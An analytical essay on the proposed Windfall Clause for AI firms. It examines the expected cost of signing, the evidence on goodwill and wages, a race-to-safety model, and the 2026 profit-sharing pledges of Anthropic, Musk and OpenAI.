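# Why AI Firms Would Sign a Windfall Clause

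## The pledge and the argument that signing costs little

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company developing artificial intelligence promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Signing is voluntary, but the promise is binding afterwards. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe set out the proposal in 2020 as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sketched the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He suggested that a firm's profits above a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, would go to humanity at large.

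O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worried that a handful of firms could capture most of the wealth from advanced AI while large numbers of people lost their work. They thought this unlikely but not implausible, and wanted firms to commit to sharing such profits before any of them could see the profits coming. The money would go to a "distributor", which would spend it for broad benefit and, as the other party to the contract, could sue a firm that did not pay.

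Signing is voluntary, so firms need a reason to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain general goodwill, better relations with its employees and lower political risk, meaning a smaller chance that a government taxes, regulates or seizes the firm in ways that harm it. Studies of other companies offer some evidence of how much these gains are worth. If the promise costs the firm very little at the time of signing, even small gains could justify it.

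### What a signatory would owe

The sum due depends on a schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues call the windfall function. It compares a firm's annual pre-tax profits with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Tying the schedule to world output keeps it relevant as the economy grows, because a profit that looks enormous today may look ordinary in a much richer world. Their version is an illustration, not a final proposal. The table gives its rates, with dollar equivalents for a world economy of $128 trillion, the approximate 2026 figure in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts.

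| Profits as a share of gross world product | Same bracket in 2026 dollars | Share of profits in the bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

The rates are marginal, as in an income tax, so crossing a threshold never leaves a firm with less money. O'Keefe and colleagues use "windfall" only for profits of roughly 1% of gross world product or more. The 1% rate below that level is about what a typical large American company already gives away. It is partly meant to get firms used to paying, because a firm that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

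In their worked example, a firm earns profits of $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars, and gross world product is $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

In 2018 Saudi Aramco, the state oil firm, was the only company whose profits reached even the 1% bracket. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. Apple has since reached the 1% bracket. Its net income for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 was $132.18 billion, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), and the schedule counts profits before tax, which are higher. The threshold was $126.3 billion on the April projection in the IMF's *World Economic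 Outlook* (2026) and is about $128 billion on the October one, so Apple's profits exceed it on either projection. If Apple had signed, it would owe at least about $40 million for the year. If operating income exceeded net income over the whole year by the same proportion as in the last quarter, profits before tax were nearer $153 billion and Apple would owe about $250 million. Either sum is trivial for Apple, and the 20% bracket still begins at almost ten times its net income.

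### What the promise costs on the day of signing

The expected cost of a pledge is the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it, discounted for the delay. A pledge that will probably never fall due therefore costs much less than its face value. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and otherwise owes nothing. If it reaches that profit, it pays $488.12 billion every year from then on. They discount at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms.

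Payments begin 41 years after signing, so the calculation in billions of dollars is

488.12 × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = 64.9

and 1% of that is $649 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues make a small discounting error, though it doesn't change the overall conclusion. Discounting at 10% normally means dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay, which makes a dollar due next year worth about 91 cents today. They multiply by 0.9 instead, which makes it worth 90 cents. The difference compounds over four decades, and the usual method gives about $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than their figure.

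They compare their $649 million with the gifts of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. They conclude that even an optimistic firm would take on a cost only 60% above what the leading corporate donor gave. This comparison makes the Clause look too expensive, because Gilead's figure is one year's giving, while the cost of the Clause is a single sum that represents every payment the firm might ever make. Spread evenly over the years at 10%, $1.08 billion is about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Gilead gave.

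On these assumptions the promise costs little, mainly because 2060 was far away. At a 5% discount rate, the expected cost rises to about $13.9 billion, with the odds and the payments unchanged. If the rate stays at 10% and the annual payment stays the same, but the firm has a 10% chance of the windfall in ten years' time, the expected cost is about $207 billion, some 190 times the corrected figure. The better odds multiply the cost by ten, and having the windfall arrive 31 years earlier multiplies it by nineteen. Even this estimate is somewhat low, because the world economy will be smaller in ten years than in the 2060 example, so more of a $5 trillion profit would fall in the 20% bracket.

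No board would sign away an expected $207 billion for goodwill. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues warn that "the clock is ticking". Once a firm has a clear prospect of a windfall, the Clause becomes expensive and the firm is unlikely to sign. The claim that signing costs little therefore holds for a given firm only until it has that prospect.

### Who would sign and who would hold back

O'Keefe and colleagues also make an argument that holds even if a windfall is likely. They say a firm that earned several percent of world output amid mass unemployment could not count on keeping it all, because governments would face immense pressure to tax its profits or seize its assets. The firm might well lose more that way than under the Clause. If it is going to lose the money in any case, it does better to pledge it beforehand, because a voluntary pledge earns goodwill that paying taxes does not.

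O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing a firm that has signed, and the firm could end up paying twice. They tentatively recommend that a well-designed and widely accepted tax should replace the obligation, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. Their shorter conference paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues' *The Windfall Clause* (2019), has a simpler term that releases the firm once its taxes and donations together pass some reasonable limit. The argument that signing costs little is fairly good if the contract includes a term like that. Otherwise it rests on the hope that governments will be more lenient with a firm that has already promised to share, and a government short of money may not be swayed by a promise that largely benefits foreigners. O'Keefe and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the money abroad,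 because other countries would object if the host government seized a firm that had pledged to pay them too.

O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the timing favors signing. A firm gains goodwill as soon as it signs, while any payment would come decades later. A firm that discounts the future would therefore benefit even if the goodwill and the payment were equal in size. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that people reward a promise now for money they may never see. O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a "convincing, costly signal" of ethical intent, but it is hard for a signal to be costly when the argument for sending it is that it costs almost nothing. Employees and officials can also work out how little the firm expects to lose by signing, and may give it less credit as a result.

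They do answer a related objection, that a pledge cannot both cost firms little and be valuable to the public. They reply that some of the public value needs no payment, because people who know that a pledge exists may worry less about losing their livelihoods to AI. They also argue that shareholders discount a distant cost at 10% a year, while the public has no reason to discount a lasting concentration of power so steeply. This explains how the Clause could be worth more to the world than it costs the firm, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to expect credit for signing.

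A more damaging objection is that the firms most likely to earn a windfall have the least reason to sign, because the expected cost rises with a firm's chance of winning. The Clause could fill up with companies that will never owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues more or less concede this. In answering a separate worry, that signatories would look boastful, they point out that a firm's willingness to sign should count as evidence *against* its being close to a windfall. Their main remedy is to get signatures early, while nobody knows who will win. They also suggest tailoring the schedule so that a firm with better prospects promises a smaller share. That would even out the expected cost, but it would also collect the least from the firm most likely to have something to give.

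Investors are another obstacle. If two laboratories are raising money and only one has signed, the other can offer a higher return in the outcome that AI investors are hoping for. O'Keefe and colleagues argue elsewhere in their report that windfall profits are so improbable that they make up very little of a firm's present value. That is plausible for Apple, but much less so for a young company whose valuation rests on a small chance of enormous success. If the whole value of such a company lay in the $5 trillion outcome, the Clause would take about a tenth of it before tax, and the share would climb towards 18% as profits approached a tenth of gross world product. Investors would notice a discount of that size, though it might not decide which laboratory wins.

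O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the firm could pay in shares instead of cash, and could sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. Paying in shares does not help by itself. A firm can always sell shares to raise cash, or use cash to buy back shares, so investors care about how much of the future profit leaves the company. Exempting new shares protects new investors, but it also shrinks the pledge. If a start-up signs with 100 shares outstanding and later issues 900 exempt ones, its obligation falls to a tenth of the original. O'Keefe and colleagues present the remedy as provisional, and they allow that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid distorting investment.

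A firm might also sign for a bad reason. Its chief executive collects the praise at once, while the cost falls years later on shareholders, few of whom may have owned the company when it signed. O'Keefe and colleagues have no direct answer to this. They assume that managers respect their legal duties to the company, and they argue that a promise with a low expected cost is compatible with those duties. Vanity can explain why a firm might sign, but a signature obtained this way is no evidence that signing was good for the firm. The executive's successor will also have little personal stake in the pledge.

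### A model in which signing makes the race safer

All the reasons so far depend on how outsiders respond to the pledge. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found a reason that does not depend on their response. Firms in the model sign because the Clause makes a dangerous competition safer for them.

The argument starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several firms race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to permanently change most of economic and social life. Each firm has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down because its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would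 leave every firm with nothing.

If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 a firm is as happy for its rival to win as to win itself, and at e = 1 it finds the rival's victory as bad as disaster. When all capabilities are known, the leading firm picks a safety level equal to its lead over the second firm divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leading firm with a narrow lead and high enmity will therefore choose a low safety level.

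The Clause adds two quantities. One is the share of the prize that the winner must donate, t. The other is "donation enmity", d, which measures how far the donations miss what a firm itself values. At d = 0 a firm is as glad to see the money go to the chosen causes as to keep it, and at d = 1 it regards the donation as no better than disaster. Provided disaster does not strike, the payoffs become:

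- winner: 1 − td
- loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d)

As t rises, the payoffs from winning and losing approach each other, and when the winner donates everything, both equal 1 − d. Nobody then has a reason to skimp on safety, so the leader chooses full safety.

A firm that signs gives up part of the prize in return for a much better chance that there will be a prize. A Clause that donates everything is worth joining whenever 1 − d is at least as large as the payoff the firm expects without one. Bova and colleagues' standard case has two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an e of 0.5. Their formulas give a 23% risk of disaster without the Clause and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm, so both firms gain by signing as long as d is below about 0.42.

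When the race is more dangerous, firms would sign at higher values of d because they expect less without the Clause. With five firms instead of two, the leader's margin is usually smaller, the risk of disaster rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33. Firms would then sign at any d up to 0.67. Since that limit is higher than e, a firm could dislike the donations more than losing to a rival and still sign. Greater enmity and a smaller spread of capabilities also raise the limit on d.

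Bova and colleagues then conclude that a firm that signed without knowing everyone's capabilities would rarely want to leave once it learned them. A leader with a narrow lead knows it is about to run a serious risk, and it would gain a great deal from a pact that removes the pressure to take it. For example, if d is 0.4, a leader that would choose a safety level of 0.5 on its own moves to full safety under a Clause donating 62.5% of the prize, and its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The losers gain whenever the leader does. Any leader that falls short of full safety would accept some Clause, provided d is no more than 0.5.

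A leader that would accept some Clause may not want to keep the one it has already signed. The early Clause that guarantees safety donates the whole prize and leaves the leader with 1 − d, which is 0.6 in this example. A leader that would otherwise have chosen 0.5 stays in, but one far enough ahead to choose 0.8 would rather have no Clause. Bova and colleagues accept that a leader would want to renegotiate but maintain that it would still prefer the original to nothing. Their own condition for the leader does not support this. In the two-firm case, with d at 0.4, the leader would be better off without the early Clause in about 72% of draws. In 56% of draws, its lead is so large that it would be fully safe anyway, so the Clause only reduces its payoff. In a desperate race, with five firms, a maximum capability of 1 and e at 1, the leader would prefer to leave only about 1% of the time. The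 result on withdrawal therefore holds for close and dangerous races but fails for a race with a comfortable front-runner, which is also the firm that had least reason to sign.

The model depends on several assumptions. The Clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so each firm compares universal membership with none, and a single holdout, perhaps in another country, blocks the agreement. The model also assumes that disaster ruins all firms equally. A firm that expected to survive an accident, or expected the public to bear the harm, would gain less from safety. Another assumption is that no firm can earn a windfall without some risk of disaster. A firm that foresaw enormous profits from perfectly safe products would have only the donation to consider. The firms must also believe that the winner will pay. The result holds even if transformative AI is unlikely, because both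 the gain and the sacrifice occur only if it arrives.

The model gives every firm the same d, which assumes that the causes are settled in advance and suit all firms equally. Suppose instead that the winner's managers choose where the money goes. They lose nothing by donating, since they fund what they would have funded anyway, and the losers like the donations no better than they like the rival's victory. The payoffs return to 1 and 1 − e, as they were without a Clause, and firms are as tempted to cut safety as before. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign, but in this model, the more influence the winner has, the less its rivals gain by signing.

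## What studies of other companies show about customers, staff and governments

O'Keefe and colleagues use research on corporate social responsibility as evidence that a firm could gain from how customers, staff and governments respond to its signing. Corporate social responsibility means a company's spending or conduct for social ends beyond what the law requires. Most of this research concerns firms that were already spending money or already had a good reputation, whereas a firm that signs the clause has only made a promise.

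### Customers and investors

O'Keefe and colleagues expect goodwill to help business most at large, well-known firms that sell to the public. They cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Marc Orlitzky and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that more responsible firms tend to have better financial results. The suggested explanation is a "virtuous cycle" in which responsible conduct improves a firm's reputation, which raises its profits, which then pay for more responsible conduct.

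The last step of this cycle weakens the correlation as a reason to sign. If profitable firms give more because they can afford to, responsibility and profits will go together even if giving wins no customers. A survey of 1,067 Brazilian firms provides some evidence of this. Rauter, in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, reports that larger and better-paying firms were more likely to invest in environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Good management could also produce both high profits and responsible conduct, and pooling many correlations doesn't separate these explanations.

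The evidence on investors also leaves cause and effect unclear. Orlitzky and Benjamin found in a 2001 meta-analysis that firms with better reputations for responsibility carry less risk, especially total market risk, which measures how widely a share price swings. This fits the idea that a good reputation works like insurance, because people who trust a firm may forgive it more readily when something goes wrong. But a stable firm can also plan its giving more easily than an unstable one, so low risk may lead to the good reputation.

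In their notes, O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a more skeptical scholar, David Vogel, who thinks responsibility makes business sense only for firms that build their identity around it and firms with visible brands that activists have targeted or might target. A leading AI company could well be in the second group.

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) cites studies in which customers paid more for products tied to charitable donations. Those purchases helped a charity directly. Buying a subscription from a firm that has signed the clause sends nothing to charity unless the firm's profits exceed about $128 billion a year.

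### Where the 38% wage figure comes from

O'Keefe and colleagues write that firms with a strong reputation for responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They cite a 2013 journal article by the Oslo economists Nyborg and Zhang, who had already reported the figure in a 2011 working paper, *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?*

The study combined Norwegian government records on 108,916 full-time employees with surveys by Universum, a company that advises employers on recruitment. Universum asked students and young professionals to pick up to five ideal employers from a list and to tick the qualities they associated with each. A firm's responsibility score is the share of people picking it who also ticked "corporate social responsibility". Firms that nobody picked have no score, so the sample contains only employers that some people wanted to work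 for.

The 38% is the predicted pay gap between a firm that everyone considers responsible (a score of 1) and a firm with a score of 0, but no firm scored above 0.88. The figure also overstates the predicted gap, because Nyborg and Zhang's regression uses the logarithm of pay, and their coefficient of −0.385 corresponds to pay that is 32% lower.

The gap shrinks further after controlling for industry, since some of it reflects differences between industries such as health care and oil. The table shows the coefficients converted to percentages.

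| What the estimate adjusts for | Men's pay at a score of 1 compared with 0 | Women's pay at a score of 1 compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics and region | 32% lower (men and women together) | 32% lower (men and women together) |
| The same, plus industry | 21% lower | 2% lower |
| The same, plus the firm's other reputed qualities | 17% lower | 6% lower |
| All of these, only staff educated beyond high school | 18% lower | 3% lower |

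Real firms also differ by much less than the full range of the score. After controlling for industry and other qualities, a difference of one standard deviation in the score (about 0.18) is associated with about 3% lower pay for men and 1% lower pay for women. Even this gap may reflect shorter hours rather than lower wage rates, because the records give annual income but not hours worked.

Nyborg and Zhang also ran a check using only the survey of young professionals, who reported their own hourly wages and whether they considered their current employer responsible. They found no clear relationship between wages and perceived responsibility. The check included 3,362 people in 2006 and 3,060 in 2007, all highly educated in fields such as engineering, IT and business. Nyborg and Zhang prefer the government records because those cover far more people, but the survey respondents look more like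 the staff of an AI firm.

By contrast, an earlier study by the economist Robert Frank found that less responsible employers paid recent Cornell graduates much more, after adjusting for courses and grades.

### Experiments with job seekers

Pay could be lower at responsible firms because less able people choose to work there. An experiment can rule this out by changing only what applicants know about the employer.

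Burbano hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, who did not know they were in an experiment, and offered them a one-minute task interpreting an image. A randomly chosen 342 of them read about the employer's charitable giving, while 92 others did not. Burbano then asked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for the task. An amount was later drawn at random, and anyone who had turned it down lost the task, so they had reason to answer honestly.

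Workers who had read about the donations would work for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. This 11% gap is only marginally significant. It came mainly from workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for about 7 cents more than the others but gave up most of that premium when they learned of the donations. Burbano also ran an experiment on Elance, a freelancing site with larger jobs, where applicants to a real start-up bid 44% less after learning about its social responsibility. That figure is less certain than it may appear, because it is hard to recruit many workers for one job on Elance, so samples there are smaller.

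Some of the Mechanical Turk workers read that the firm had given 1% of its profits to charity the year before. Others read that it would give ten cents once they finished the job. Burbano found no statistically significant difference between the messages' effects, but fewer than 100 people read each one, so the study could have missed a modest difference. It seems that a promise can work about as well as a past donation, at least when the promise is due within minutes.

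The Brazilian research covers a larger market and more realistic jobs. Rauter and his co-authors worked with Catho, which Colonnelli's *Polarizing Corporations* describes as the country's largest job platform. Job seekers rated invented advertisements on a seven-point scale and in return received real openings that matched their preferences. They valued a signal of ESG practices at about 10% of average wages, similar to the value they put on a meal allowance or a private pension. The signal raised their interest about 60% as much as the option to work from home did.

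Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues found in *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* that preferences for ESG were strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. This is encouraging for AI firms, which recruit many highly educated people. However, Rauter reports that the highly educated valued good governance more than others did, while interest in social practices did not vary much between groups. A promise to share profits with the world is closer to a social practice than to good governance.

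Job seekers may also respond to the work itself. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that socially oriented work attracted more applicants, and more productive ones. Signing the Clause would not change an engineer's job, so this result applies less well to the Clause than Burbano's does.

Burbano's explanation is that workers expect an employer that is generous to strangers to treat its staff fairly. She found some support for this in a survey of the Mechanical Turk workers. *Corporate social responsibility as a signal in the labor market* (2026) tests a version of the idea in an experiment where workers might later need their employer's help. If workers read generosity as a sign of how they will be treated, it should matter more to them when they might need that help. The overall results did not fully support the theory,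 though an exploratory analysis found the expected pattern among men but not among women.

O'Keefe and colleagues also expect staff to work harder for a signatory. They cite a laboratory game by Hannes Koppel and Tobias Regner in which workers put in more effort when donations to charity were higher. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* reviews similar laboratory evidence and attributes part of the effect to responsible groups attracting cooperative people. The workers in Koppel and Regner's game, though, were responding to actual donations rather than a promise of future ones.

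### When good deeds excuse bad ones

Doing good can make people feel entitled to behave badly afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni found that an employer's responsibility programme can lead its staff to misbehave in this way. By contrast, Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, asked full-time American workers about their intentions and found them less willing to lie to a responsible employer, apparently because they would feel worse about it. But intentions are weaker evidence than conduct, and a pledge could make staff behave better or worse.

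O'Keefe and colleagues discuss licensing, in which a firm's managers might feel free to act less ethically elsewhere after signing the Clause, or might use the signature as political cover. They reply that many policies, including the Clause, are worth pursuing despite this risk, and that governments and the public should keep pressing signatories to honor the Clause. This is a reasonable answer for the public, although they don't estimate how large the effect might be. It is less useful to a firm deciding whether to sign, because the firm itself would bear the consequences of any misconduct by its staff. The Clause may also be unusually prone to licensing, since managers could feel generous decades before the firm gave anything away.

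### Governments

The claim about political risk has the weakest evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues think that people who expect to benefit from the Clause might press their government to leave a signatory alone. Their endnotes draw heavily on legal writing about mining, oil and other large projects, where companies speak of needing a "social license to operate" from the people nearby. One of the works they quote describes a "widespread belief" that community spending is critical to getting this license. This belief does not show that governments actually tax or seize generous firms less often. Mining companies also differ from signatories because they spend the money now, on people who can obstruct the mine.

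Giving can influence politicians more directly. Marianne Bertrand and three co-authors examine corporate philanthropy as a tool for political influence in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020). A firm could support a charity that a particular legislator cares about, and stop if the legislator becomes unhelpful. The Clause is badly suited to this because any money would probably arrive long after today's officials have left office, and the firm cannot withdraw the promise. These features also make the pledge better for the public.

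O'Keefe and colleagues cite one historical case of a firm that tried to protect itself by offering a gift. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. The profits became a political liability, and the company worried about criticism and nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars, to support social welfare in the colony. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

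O'Keefe and colleagues present this as a precedent for sharing unexpected profits, but the colony never got the money. The case shows that managers thought a gift might protect them, but not whether they were right. It also suggests that an offer to share profits can be awkward for the government that receives it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this worry is smaller today because public companies publish their accounts. However, accounts show only past profits, while a pledge may suggest that a firm expects enormous ones. They accept that if politicians read the Clause this way, signatories could become central targets for nationalization.

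### How much goodwill the pledge would have to earn

The corrected cost of the pledge in the 2060 example is $108 million a year in 2010 dollars, or roughly $124 million in 2018 dollars. In their notes, O'Keefe and colleagues put the 2018 pay of AI specialists at top firms at $300,000 to $500,000. A firm with 5,000 specialists earning $400,000 each would pay them $2 billion a year. If the pledge led them to accept about 6% less, the savings on pay alone would cover its cost.

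That is around twice the gap associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in reputation among Norwegian men, but less than the 10% in Brazil. So the recruitment argument is plausible for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall. It fails for a firm with a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years, because the pledge would cost more than $20 billion a year, over ten times the firm's wage bill.

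Even the 6% may be hard to reach with a promise. *A Theoretical Survey of Corporate Social Responsibility* treats responsibility as a "credence attribute", a quality that outsiders cannot easily verify. This tempts firms to exaggerate it, though disclosure and certification can help. Outsiders could confirm that a firm had signed the Clause but would have to wait decades to see whether it paid. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that goodwill depends on convincing people that the signatory means to keep its word, which they call "a challenging bar to meet".

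AI staff also differ from the workers in these studies in that many own shares in their employer. The Clause would take some of the windfall from them too, whereas Burbano's workers lost nothing when their employer gave to charity. Some staff might still prefer to work for a signatory, but if they also accepted lower wages, they would give up both pay and part of the windfall on their shares.

The recruitment advantage also depends on rivals not signing. A firm that signs alone can stand out to applicants who care about such commitments, but if every competitor signed, as Bova and colleagues' model requires, no AI firm could use the Clause to attract staff from another.

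## What AI firms have pledged, and under what pressure

No AI firm appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In October 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reviewed the industry's plans for sharing its wealth and described a company fund, a foundation and a policy proposal, but no contract with an outside body that could sue for the money. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, works on ways to share AI wealth widely, but a contract also needs a firm willing to sign.

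The nearest real pledge comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic said the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and could, for example, address the effects of AI on workers.

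"Every 50%" could be measured from the baseline or from the previous step. Suppose the company's value rises tenfold. If every step is measured from the baseline, that is an increase of 900%, or eighteen steps, and the Fund could reach 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41% of the company. If each step is measured from the previous one, the value must grow by 50% each time. The fifth step comes at 7.6 times the baseline and the sixth at 11.4 times, so the Fund could reach only 5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%.

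Anthropic settled the question eight days later, when it filed for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the filing, shows that each step counts from the previous milestone, starting at the IPO price. The 15% reading is therefore correct, though the figure is nearer 14% if each new issue dilutes the shares the Fund already holds. The share price must also have been above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), so the first milestone is $124.50.

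In the same filing, Anthropic reported that it had already contributed the first 5%, or 846,840,960 shares. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote.

The shares have not left the company, however. The Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, and for accounting purposes Anthropic does not treat the shares as outstanding while the Fund holds them. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, explained that an LLC has no duty to give anything away, whereas a foundation must pay out 5% of its assets each year. He also said that Anthropic could take all the money back.

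Anthropic said it chose an LLC so that it could adjust between different forms of giving. This is a reasonable point. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. A fund meant to help displaced workers might need to make such payments. But Anthropic could have kept this flexibility and still committed itself to giving, by signing a contract that fixed the amount and left the method open.

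| | Windfall Clause | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Annual profits above about $128 billion | 5% at once, then up to 2% more at each share-price milestone |
| Form of payment | Money each year, or possibly shares | Non-voting Anthropic shares |
| Duty to pay | A contract that the distributor can enforce in court | None; the board decides on further shares and on all payouts |
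| Control of the money | An outside distributor | Anthropic's board, until it approves a governance structure for the Fund |

A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the rest. People who do not profit from Anthropic's shares therefore choose most of the directors, who control the Fund, which is some reason to expect the money to reach the public. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But experts told Ortutay (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

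If the board does give the shares away, the Fund will give more than the Clause would require at most levels of profit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $7.4 billion of profit a year, and under the Clause it would owe nothing until it earned seventeen times as much. Even at profits of $1.28 trillion, where the 20% bracket begins, it would owe only $11.5 billion, while a 5% shareholding would be a claim on $64 billion of the same profits before tax. The Clause would yield more than a 5% stake only if profits passed about $1.6 trillion a year, and more than a 15% stake only if they passed about $4.9 trillion.

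Anthropic committed 5% of itself even though investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. This seems to weaken the argument that firms will promise a lot only while a windfall is remote, but Anthropic has not yet parted with anything. The cost of the Fund depends on what the board later decides to give, which could be very little. The promise has been cheap so far because payment is optional, rather than because payment is unlikely, which was the reason O'Keefe and colleagues expected.

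Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. Only 5% of that is new. The rest comes from the founders, who have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and from a program in which employees pledge shares and the company matches them. Anthropic did not say how much comes from each. The founders' donations cost other shareholders nothing, but the matching program is a company expense.

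### Musk's shares and OpenAI's proposal

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, to "every kid in America" in 2027. Musk was replying to Anthropic's post about the Fund and recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". AP's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) put the cost at about $10.66 billion, based on 73 million children and a share price of $146.03. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, put it at $10.8 billion, about 1% of Musk's holding in the company.

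Musk gave no details of how the gift would work, though he called it "the first of many". Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Musk could save about $7 billion in taxes by making the gift through a charitable vehicle, and doubted that $150 of stock would do much for anyone. The promise has little in common with the Clause. It comes from a shareholder rather than a firm, it does not grow with profits, and nobody outside the United States would benefit. Its one advantage over Anthropic's Fund is that the recipients would own the shares outright, so neither Musk nor SpaceX could decide later how to spend the money.

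OpenAI has made a proposal rather than a pledge. In April 2026, it suggested that the United States create a Public Wealth Fund with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. The fund would invest in a range of assets and distribute the returns directly to people, whether or not they owned any investments. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has promised $1 billion as it expands its grantmaking. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn, which was closer to the Clause, but it has since dropped the cap.

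A public fund of this kind would deal with one of the main obstacles to signing the Clause, that a firm signing alone may look worse to investors than its rivals. If the fund held stakes across the whole industry, no firm would be at a disadvantage. But OpenAI owes nothing unless a government acts, and it can take credit for the idea in the meantime.

### Stated reasons and likely pressures

Anthropic's own explanation is that AI could create enormous economic value while causing instability for many workers. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem, and said that "bolder approaches may be needed". It also said that the Fund directs to the public the kind of equity that technology companies commonly give their executives in escalating share awards. Its president, Daniela Amodei, had told Fortune (2026) in an interview published in June that the founders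 see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run.

The company's history lends this some support. According to Anthropic, the founders made their 80% pledge when they started the company, and the matching program has run since then, so neither can be a response to the events of 2026. The Fund is newer and came at a convenient time.

Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the pledge came before a planned record IPO and as public reactions to AI were growing more negative. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, wrote that "Anthropic is playing games here" and accused the company of courting public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

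Anthropic may also have announced the Fund before its IPO simply to inform investors. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an early announcement helps investors "know what they're buying". If Anthropic had set aside the shares after its IPO, new shareholders would have borne part of a cost they hadn't been warned about. Announcing first let buyers account for the Fund in the price they were willing to pay.

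Buyers do not seem to have minded the Fund much. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the IPO and an accompanying private sale, and Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price. This is only modest evidence that a pledge would not send investors to a rival, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the Fund, and investors may have expected the board to spend little of it.

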